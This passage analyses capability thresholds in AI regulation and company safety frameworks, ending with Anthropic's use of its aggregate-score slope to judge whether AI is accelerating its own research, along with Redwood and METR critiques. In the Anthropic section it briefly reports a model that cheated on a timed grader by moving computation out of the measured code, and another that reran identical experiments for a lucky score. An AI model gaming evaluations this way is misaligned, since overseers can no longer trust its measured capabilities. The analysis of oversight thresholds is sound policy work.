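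California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, sets its limit ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, and counts later fine-tuning along with the original training run. Developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework. *Common Elements* quotes the requirement that the framework define thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as one of contributing to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Whether a developer must publish a framework therefore depends on compute and revenue, but the developer chooses its own tests and capability thresholds.

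A benchmark score isn't available until there is a model to test, but a developer can calculate compute in advance. For a standard language model, a common approximation is:

training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

A model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs about 1.8 × 10^25 operations, so its developer knows before training starts that it will exceed the EU threshold of 10^25. A regulator can check the figure against the hardware, since 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second will reach 10^25 in about 29 days. Because developers can predict a model's compute, Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the condition, even if training has not finished.

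### How compute and capability drift apart

A fixed limit on compute misses some capable models because better training methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute. If the amount needed falls to a third each year, then after three years a model as capable as one that needed 10^25 operations will need only 3.7 × 10^23, far below the EU limit. As chips improve and budgets grow, more companies will also train models that exceed the limit but are well behind the frontier.

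The second problem worried the independent experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter in the EU's July 2025 Code of Practice, a voluntary way to comply with the Act. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they say they wrote it for about 5 to 15 providers, but cite estimates that hundreds of models will exceed the limit within a few years. They suggest raising the limit, making it quicker to contest the presumption, or exploring thresholds that take capability into account.

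Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that by April 2026 the Commission had not committed to updating the compute limit, although he expected tens of models to pass it in the following months. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) described an internal note that made reviewing the limit a priority for the year and gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk. The Commission may therefore change the limit before it develops an alternative to compute.

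Computation at the time of use weakens the link further. Reasoning models do better when they can work on a problem for longer, and AISI found that results on its simulated attacks were still improving at 100 million tokens per attempt. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so an attempt of that length by the 200-billion-parameter model would use roughly 4 × 10^19 operations, while its training used about 450,000 times as many. A user can therefore make the model noticeably better at attacks with a tiny fraction of the computation set as the legal limit, and the EU limit counts only training.

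Before reasoning models appeared, Ren and colleagues found that compute tracked hazardous knowledge. Their finding is a reasonable defence of compute as a rough filter for models of that period, but weaker support for using it now.

An aggregate score would be better than a compute threshold at catching capable models trained with little compute and excluding weak models trained with a lot. But the score is available too late to give notice of a training run, it can change when the publisher revises the battery, and a company can lower it by testing badly. A law could use compute to determine who must notify the regulator before training, and a score on a specified version of a battery to determine which finished models need a full assessment. The AI Act already allows much of this, because the Commission can supplement the Act's benchmarks and indicators without new legislation.

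### Effective compute as a testing interval

Some early company policies tried to account for better methods by counting "effective compute", the amount of computation a developer would have needed to reach the same performance with an older, fixed method. If a company doubles its actual compute and its new methods are twice as efficient, effective compute rises fourfold.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company replaced in February 2026, required a comprehensive assessment of a model under either of two conditions. The first was that its performance on automated tests in risky subjects had improved by the equivalent of a fourfold increase in effective compute. The second was that six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Anthropic said it used calendar time for the second condition because it had no good measure of what those improvements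 added. A model that met neither condition needed no further testing unless the officer responsible for the policy decided otherwise.

The policy measured the rise from the last fully assessed model, so several smaller rises could add up to reach the trigger. METR's template uses the same fourfold and six-month intervals for companies that have passed its first thresholds.

The Korean company Naver aims to evaluate its systems every three months, or sooner if performance increases sixfold, and treats compute as an indicator of performance. The sixfold rule matters only when performance rises that much within three months, for example because the company has finished a much larger model, so the regular schedule triggers most evaluations.

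These intervals work only if a model that was safely below a capability threshold stays below it after a smaller rise, which depends on how far below it was. A threefold increase could be harmless for a model that fails every step of a cyberattack but dangerous for one that completes 28 of 32. The EU's Code requires providers to run lighter tests at trigger points that they define and justify, such as an amount of compute or a stage of development.

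### Exemption by comparison with a safe model

The Code also lets a provider do less when a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have completed the Code's full risk assessment, or have been on the market before July 2025. The provider also needs detailed knowledge of the reference model and no other good reason to think that its risks are unacceptable. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

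- The provider foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on light benchmarks of general capability and of capabilities specific to the risk.
- The provider knows of no other difference that could materially increase the risk.

Providers apply these conditions separately to each risk, so the Code would treat Models B and C from the first section differently even though both have an aggregate score of 70. If Model C is the reference, Model B can qualify for cyber, where it scores 50 against Model C's 90, but not for biology, where it scores 90 against Model C's 50. A rule that compared only aggregate scores would exempt Model B from both assessments.

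A model that qualifies does not need independent outside evaluators, and the provider does not have to give outsiders free access for testing after release. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the provider can also skip updating its report to the regulator every six months. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that the provider need not publish summaries of its framework and reports. If the reference model later loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped.

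Other frameworks accept less evidence for a similar conclusion. G42, an Abu Dhabi company, presumes its model is below a threshold if, on public benchmarks relevant to the hazard, it does worse than another company's model that is "definitively below" that threshold. METR's template says a company can sometimes argue this from general capabilities alone.

Equal general scores are weak grounds for a lighter assessment, because adding a cyber test to the broad battery made the predictions in the earlier worked example more accurate. The Code is right to require both kinds of evidence, but two models that match on both can still differ noticeably. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5 would have looked equal in a comparison of general scores and the ability to find software flaws, but they differed in their ability to write working attacks.

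The case for an exemption is much stronger when the two models have a common origin. The talk *The EU Code of Practice*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains a large model (Opus), a medium one (Sonnet) and a small one (Haiku) at the same time. If the company can show that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to the other two, it will have little more to do for them. A smaller model with similar training data and lower scores on every test probably has no dangerous skill that the larger one lacks. The same scores would be weaker evidence for a model trained with a new method.

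Measurement error also complicates the comparison. Suppose a new model is exactly as capable as the reference model on ten benchmarks, and each score has an independent standard error of 1 point. The new model will score no higher on all ten only about once in a thousand comparisons. If the provider disregards differences of up to 3 points, the new model will pass on all ten 84 per cent of the time. But a model whose true score on a cyber benchmark is 5 points higher than the reference model's will also pass on that benchmark about 8 per cent of the time. The Code allows a "negligible margin of error" but also requires a safety margin wide enough to cover uncertainty, which makes passing harder. It gives no figure for either.

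Small allowances could also add up if a company used each exempted model as the next reference. The rule that a newer reference model must have completed the full assessment should prevent this, provided the regulator does not accept a shortened assessment as a full one. Another weakness is that the exemption removes outside evaluators on the basis of the provider's own benchmark results, although the provider must justify the comparison to the regulator, which can ask for samples of the test results.

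The Code's exemption from its security commitment is looser. A provider need not protect a model against theft if the model's capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download. The exemption is sensible if the downloadable model is better at everything dangerous, since a thief would gain nothing. But the sentence does not specify which capabilities to compare, and a model that is weaker overall than a downloadable one could still be better at biology.

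### Rules that require evidence about the hazard

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses general capability mainly to decide which models to assess. It covers every frontier model the company plans to release and updates with unexpectedly large gains. The assessment itself requires evidence about a particular hazard. Version 2, from April 2025, places a model at the High level for cybersecurity if the model removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. At the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet the Critical standard. The framework defines both levels in words, so OpenAI has to judge whether test results show the ability described.

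OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra, the model behind the partial halt described earlier, was its first model to reach the Critical level for cyber. OpenAI began releasing the model two days after the designation, which implies that it considered its safeguards sufficient by then. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities.

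These safeguards target one hazard, so a general score would have been a poor basis for them. Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had the same score on the Intelligence Index, and that score could not have shown which functions OpenAI needed to restrict. But outsiders can't easily check the result of OpenAI's approach, because the company writes the definition and interprets the tests, and its leadership makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. A fixed cut-off would leave the company less discretion.

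Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (version 3.0, September 2025) defines "Critical Capability Levels" in words for each hazard. DeepMind has also run early warning tests for these hazards and set a numerical alert threshold, a score that suggests a model might reach the critical level before the next round of testing. In 2025 DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyber but not the critical level, and that the company would test more often and speed up its work on safeguards.

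Like the cost-based cut-off on an aggregate score, an alert threshold gives a developer time to prepare, but it applies to scores from tests of the hazard itself. A large enough jump in capability between models would still leave DeepMind without a warning.

Meta's framework requires more direct evidence of harm. Its thresholds start from an intolerable outcome and describe how someone could use a model to cause it. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) calls these outcome-based thresholds. One of Meta's scenarios is a fully automated break-in at a company with up-to-date software and best-practice defences. Meta will stop development if a model would "uniquely enable" such a scenario and Meta cannot reduce the risk. To apply this rule, Meta has to know what attackers could already do without the model, which a capability test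 alone cannot establish.

xAI's framework does contain exact numbers, but they describe how a model behaves and not what it is able to do. For example, xAI will release a model only if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. A very capable model can meet this limit if it refuses reliably.

### When general progress is itself the hazard

For automated AI research, general capability is much more closely related to the danger the rules are meant to address. AI systems might improve their successors faster than people can keep them safe, and if that happened, general scores would probably rise faster.

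OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement includes a measure of general progress. A model reaches this level if it causes an improvement as large as the one from o1 to o3, two of OpenAI's earlier reasoning models, in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024, and if that pace can be sustained for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies about 20 weeks in 2024. DeepMind has a similar level for a model that has helped AI progress accelerate "substantially" from historical rates. Anthropic has used the slope of its own aggregate score.

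Rules triggered by AI speeding up AI development need a scale on which equal steps represent equal progress. They also need evidence that AI caused the acceleration, because a company might also improve its models faster if it bought five times as many chips. OpenAI calls its measure a "lagging indicator", since it can confirm the acceleration only after it has lasted several months. OpenAI's alternative trigger, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", is meant to give earlier warning but requires a specific test of research ability.

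### What each rule assumes

The last column of the table states what has to be true for each rule to work as intended.

| Rule | Measure | Cut-off | Action | Validity claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's template | General benchmarks | Blank, to be set below the best results of early 2024 | Full hazard tests | Models weaker than this on every test, with no warning from hazard benchmarks or training data, are not dangerous |
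| Magic | LiveCodeBench | Above 50% | Prepare hazard tests, or halt until they are ready | Coding skill gives early notice of the hazards |
| EU AI Act | Training compute | Above 10^25 operations | Notify the Commission and accept extra duties, unless it accepts a rebuttal | Compute identifies models at the frontier |
| California SB 53 | Training compute | Above 10^26 operations | Large developers publish a framework | Compute identifies models that could cause a catastrophe |
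| Anthropic, version 2.2 (replaced) | Effective compute, or time | Fourfold rise, or six months | Comprehensive assessment | Smaller gains will not carry a model past a threshold |
| EU Code, similarly safe models | General and risk-specific benchmarks | No higher than the reference model | Lighter assessment | Models that match on short tests pose similar risks |
| OpenAI, cyber | Cyber evaluations and judgement | High or Critical, defined in words | Safeguards before release, or during development at Critical | The tests reflect ability in real attacks |
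| Google DeepMind | Early warning tests for each hazard | Alert threshold | More testing and faster work on safeguards | Scores reach the alert level well before the critical level |
| OpenAI, self-improvement | Speed of general progress | Five times the 2024 pace for several months | Critical safeguards | AI, and not extra resources, caused the acceleration |

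## Using the rate of general improvement as a rule-out test

Since April 2026, Anthropic has used the slope of its own aggregate score, the AECI, to help judge whether AI has begun to accelerate AI research. Anthropic treats a steady slope as evidence against this. The slope is therefore a rule-out test, one whose negative result developers take to show that a capability or effect is absent.

### The threshold

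Anthropic adopted version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in February 2026 and made a small update, version 3.1, in April. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic explains that a model can reach the policy's threshold for automated AI research in either of two ways:

- It can replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost.
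- It dramatically accelerates AI progress, for example by doubling the pace, because it automates research.

Anthropic describes the second condition roughly as two years of progress in one. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the threshold still concerned a doubling in November 2026.

Only acceleration caused by AI counts toward the threshold, because Anthropic wants to detect the early stages of a feedback loop in which AI improves AI.

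The AECI measures progress from all causes, so it can't establish that AI is responsible. Anthropic argues that it is still a good place to start, because if general progress is not accelerating, the company can be "reasonably sure" that AI is not accelerating it. If progress is accelerating, the company has to find out why, and whether the gain will carry over into future progress.

Anthropic began using the rate of general improvement when its previous rule-out test stopped working. That test was a set of automated research tasks, and failure on them had shown that a model lacked skills it would probably need to speed up research. Three of the tasks had a threshold meant to represent 40 hours of expert work, and Mythos Preview passed it on two. On one, it made a piece of chip code run 399 times faster, above the threshold of 300 times. Anthropic excluded some runs in which the model cheated,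 including on one task where it moved the computation outside the part of the program that the grader timed.

### How Anthropic calculates the slope

The AECI applies the ECI's method to about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public records, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Only a few models and benchmarks link the internal results to the public ones, so AECI and ECI scores are not directly comparable.

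To measure acceleration, Anthropic takes these steps:

1. It takes the highest score of each of its models across all settings for thinking and effort.
2. It leaves out any model that did not beat all earlier ones.
3. It picks one of the remaining models as a breakpoint, which divides the record into an early part and a late part.
4. It fits a straight line to each part and divides the late slope by the early slope.

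The result is the slope ratio. A ratio of 1 means the pace has not changed, and 2 means it has doubled. Anthropic repeats the calculation with the breakpoint at each of the three models before the newest one.

The choice of breakpoint can matter a lot. In this invented example, the first four models improve by exactly 15 points a year, and Model E is 5 points above that trend.

| Model | Month | Score |
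|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 130 |
| B | 12 | 145 |
| C | 18 | 152.5 |
| D | 22 | 157.5 |
| E | 24 | 165 |

For simplicity, the late line here runs straight from the breakpoint to Model E.

| Breakpoint | Early slope | Late slope | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model B | 15 a year | 20 a year | 1.3 |
| Model C | 15 a year | 25 a year | 1.7 |
| Model D | 15 a year | 45 a year | 3.0 |

All three ratios come from one unusual model. With the breakpoint at Model D, an error of 2 points in Model E's score could move the ratio anywhere between 2.2 and 3.8. If the company had finished the same model two months later, the ratio would have been 1.5.

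### The jump at Mythos Preview

Anthropic reported slope ratios from 1.86 to 4.3 for Mythos Preview, depending on the breakpoint. The slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the breakpoint at Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview is the only model after Opus 4.6 in the second calculation, so the 4.3 ratio describes a single jump rather than a new trend. Anthropic said it did not know whether the faster pace would continue.

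The score was also uncertain. Most benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so few could measure its capability accurately. Anthropic refitted the scale 100 times, each time with a random 80 per cent of the benchmarks, and got wide error bars. It considered the choice of benchmarks the greatest source of uncertainty, because another reasonable selection could have made the model look stronger or weaker. It kept the mix of benchmarks that its staff already tracked.

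Anthropic reports that the ratio was relatively stable when it removed families of benchmarks or groups of models, but that the size of the bend varied significantly across its checks. The direction of the change is therefore much better supported than its size. Anthropic also refitted the scale at each past release date, using only the data available at the time, to see whether every model had looked like a break in the trend when it was new. This is a good check, but Anthropic gave no figures for it.

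Anthropic released Opus 4.7 nine days after announcing Mythos Preview. In the Opus 4.7 card, it fitted a line with a slope of 13.6 points a year through its eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above the line, within the usual error, while Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead. The independent estimate from public benchmarks put Mythos Preview only one or two months ahead of the trend for all companies, so part of the jump may have been Anthropic catching up with its competitors.

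thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, attributed the jump to the larger size of Mythos Preview. On this view, Anthropic gained several points once by training a bigger model, and its smaller models stayed on the old line. The result for Opus 4.7 fits that explanation well. It says less about whether Mythos Preview was speeding up research, because Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview widely for only about seven weeks when Opus 4.7 came out.

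### Anthropic's four reasons

Anthropic gave four reasons for concluding that AI had not doubled the pace of its progress.

The most direct reason was that people had made the advances behind the jump. Anthropic interviewed the researchers involved, who said the models available at the time had not helped them much. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic kept the advances secret, though it gave some external reviewers more detail.

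Anthropic also pointed out that the slope reflects past work. Any AI help in building Mythos Preview came from earlier models, so the bend could not show how much Mythos Preview itself would speed up research. Anyone can check this reasoning, and it is correct as far as it goes. But Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that this point makes the situation more worrying. If weaker models had already sped up research a lot, a stronger one would presumably speed it up more.

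The third reason was that progress speeds up by less than staff productivity does. Technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic calculated that this less than doubled the pace of progress, and that doubling it would take an increase in productivity roughly ten times larger. Outsiders can test this calculation with their own assumptions, but Anthropic did not publish its formula or the value it used for the effect of staff productivity on progress.

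Anthropic also followed up several early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution by itself. Each contribution was real, but smaller than staff had first thought, or different in kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out a person's plan. Outsiders can't check these cases either, and Anthropic acknowledged that it had looked only at positive claims.

Anthropic based the decision mainly on its daily experience with the model rather than on any of these. The model did not seem close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. In one session, Mythos Preview ran about 160 more experiments on a program it had finished optimising, most of them repeats of identical code to get a lucky measurement. In a survey of 18 staff, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50 per cent chance of doing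 so after three months of work on its tools. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

This argument assumes that AI is unlikely to double the pace of research before it can replace most researchers. Anthropic considered such an early doubling possible but improbable. In May, METR (2026) criticised a similar gap in the company's February Risk Report, saying the report overlooked the chance of substantial acceleration before full automation.

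### From faster staff to faster progress

Redwood Research disputes Anthropic's estimate of how much faster staff would have to work. Suppose that AI is as useful to a company as having everyone work L times faster at everything. Research also needs computing power for experiments, so it speeds up by less than L. Redwood further assumes that a third of AI progress comes from larger training runs, which faster staff do not affect. Its formula is:

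speed of AI progress = ⅔ × L^0.55 + ⅓

The exponent of 0.55 is uncertain, and Redwood considers values from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. The table applies the formula to several values of L.

| Staff speed-up (L) | Exponent 0.3 | Exponent 0.55 | Exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55, Redwood's best guess in April | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 4, Anthropic's staff survey in April | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 12, staff reports in the autumn | 1.7 | 2.9 | 4.1 |
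| 40, Anthropic's estimate of what a doubling needs | 2.3 | 5.4 | 9.2 |

With Redwood's preferred exponent, a doubling requires staff to work about 5.3 times faster, compared with Anthropic's figure of 40. Anthropic's figure would imply an exponent of about 0.25, a little below the lowest value Redwood finds plausible. Anthropic's conclusion for Mythos Preview still holds under most of these assumptions, but by a much smaller margin than it claimed.

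However, Redwood doubts that the survey measured L. An employee might say "four times" because today's tasks would take four times as long without AI. But without AI, the employee would do different tasks and skip many that are now quick but not very useful. Anthropic later described the survey as an informal, voluntary Slack poll with 130 responses. Staff chose from fixed options after reading an example that used a value of 1.25. Anthropic warned against treating such quick answers as reliable.

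People's estimates of their own productivity have been badly wrong before. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own view, recalls an earlier METR experiment in which software developers believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them about 20 per cent slower. METR (2026) surveyed users of AI tools, who reported a median speed-up of 3 times but a smaller increase, of 1.4 to 2 times, in the value of their work.

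Kwa bases his estimate on the amount of code merged instead of opinions. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they had from 2021 to 2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helped only with that half, their total output under a standard economic formula would be √8, or about 2.8, times its old level. This result barely changes if coding and other work are better or worse substitutes for each other than the formula assumes.

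The main weakness of Kwa's estimate is that a line of code may be worth less than it used to be. If AI needs 1.83 times as many lines for the same job, which is a rough figure from METR's experiment, the estimate falls to about 2. Kwa's central guess is 2.5, though others at METR disagree with him. In Redwood's formula, 2.8 would give about 1.5 times the usual progress. That is well short of a doubling, but it suggests that AI was already having a substantial effect.

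### Where the rule-out argument fails

The rule-out argument assumes that everything other than AI keeps contributing to progress at the old rate. It fails if another input slows down while AI's contribution grows. Suppose a company used to improve its models by 15 points a year. Then it runs short of chips, and its researchers have a harder time finding new ideas.

| Source of progress, in points a year | Before | Now, without AI | Now, with AI |
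|---|---|---|---|
| Larger training runs | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Research | 10 | 7 | 15 |
| Total | 15 | 8 | 16 |

The slope ratio is 16/15, or 1.07, so the test detects almost no acceleration, even though AI has doubled the pace of improvement from 8 points to 16.

Whether the company has reached the threshold depends on the baseline. If the baseline is the old pace, progress has not doubled and the rule-out argument works almost by definition. But the feedback loop that Anthropic wants to catch early would already be under way, and the total would rise to 20 as soon as the company could enlarge its training runs at the old rate again. Anthropic writes that it cares about the model's own contribution to the pace, which suggests comparing progress with what would have happened without AI.

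A voluntary slowdown could have the same effect as a shortage of chips. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. If a company responded by training smaller models while AI took over more of its research, its rate of improvement could stay constant.

The opposite case is also a problem, because growth in computing power can make progress much faster without counting towards the threshold. Kwa calculates that AI research would move about five times as fast if a company had eight times the computing power and its researchers were 3.5 times as productive. By his estimate, AI's own contribution would only just have reached a doubling.

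The test can also fail because the battery leaves out the relevant skills or gives them little weight. Suppose that a tenth of an aggregate score reflects skill at AI research and the rest reflects other subjects, all improving by 15 points a year. If research skill starts to improve by 30 points a year, the aggregate will rise by only 16.5. That is 1.1 times the earlier rate, a change too small to distinguish from noise, even though the skill most important to a feedback loop is improving twice as fast as before. The AECI would also not reflect progress that made models cheaper without raising the highest score.

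### The delay before acceleration shows

Even if AI doubles the pace of research and nothing else changes, the slope of capability scores takes time to steepen. Researchers have to use the new model, turn their findings into a successor, and finish training and testing it. Then the successor has to score far enough above the old trend for the difference to be distinguishable from error.

The scores of Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5 had 95 per cent intervals 8 or 9 points wide, equal to seven or eight months of progress at the old pace of 13.6 points a year. The standard error was therefore about 2.2 points. If AI doubled the pace of research on 1 January and discoveries took four months to reach a finished model, scores would gain an extra 13.6 points a year from May. They would then need almost four more months to rise two standard errors above the old trend line. At the end of August, after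 eight months of research at double speed, a new model would still have only about an even chance of scoring that high.

The delay would be shorter if new models appeared more often and their scores had smaller errors. Scoring models before release would also shorten it, but an outsider who sees only released models has to wait longer.

### How the trend continued

Anthropic kept publishing the AECI trend in later system cards. In the card for Opus 4.8, the trend came after five examples of how the model fell short of human researchers, such as making things up and skipping easy checks. The scores of Opus 5 and Mythos 5 were less than a point apart, too close to show whether the pace of improvement had changed.

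By September the company's estimates of the speed-up were higher. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the estimate was 1.5 times or more in the Opus 5.5 card and about 1.7 in the card for one of the smaller Haiku models. Anthropic had also started to measure AI's part in its research directly. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* reports that Claude was leading 26 per cent of the company's model research and development in August, compared with none in February. "Leading" means doing most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. This measure avoids the delay in the AECI, but it doesn't show how much AI speeds up progress.

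The strongest evidence came from an outside review, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic shared internal data that included benchmark scores for unreleased models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

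The newer unreleased models make it hard to argue that Anthropic made one jump with Mythos Preview and then returned to its old pace. As thezvi notes, someone who looked only at public models could still argue this. Epoch AI had already found faster progress in three of the four measures it studied in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), but attributed it to reasoning models, which appeared in 2024. METR's comparison starts a year later, so the arrival of reasoning models doesn't explain the change METR found.

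METR also considered what caused the acceleration, which cannot be determined from the slope. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and its best guess was that AI had caused most of it. People still directed the work and used AI mainly as an assistant. If METR is right, AI can speed up research a great deal without replacing researchers, which weakens the main argument Anthropic had used for Mythos Preview.

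METR acknowledged that the acceleration might be confined to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, or that Anthropic's earlier scores might have understated its progress (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for applying the RSP, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but said that publishing the details could help other companies go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

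Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they had given for Mythos 5. Under Redwood's formula, a true speed-up of 12 would make progress about 2.9 times as fast, well above the measured 1.9. The staff may have overestimated their speed-up, or computing power may limit research more than Redwood assumes. The newest model's help may also not yet have shown up in a finished successor.

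### Anthropic's change of position

METR's estimate that the pace had risen to 1.9 times the old rate left open whether AI alone had doubled it. If AI caused between half and all of the increase, its contribution would have raised the pace to between 1.45 and 1.9 times the old rate. At the upper end of METR's interval, that range would be 1.9 to 2.8. The slope could therefore no longer rule out that the threshold had been reached.

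METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR staff leaned towards thinking they had. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the evidence showed that Anthropic had already reached "dramatic acceleration".

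In the card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic stated that the model had not met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The next day it amended its prospectus for investors to state that the company had met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the card is about one model and the prospectus is about the company's research as a whole. Anthropic based the statement in the prospectus on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

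A forecast suits a threshold meant to give early warning, because by the time the slope has clearly doubled, AI may have been accelerating research for months. But a forecast is harder for outsiders to verify than a slope, because they would need Anthropic's scores for unreleased models, its computing power over time, and its estimate of how fast research would have gone without AI.
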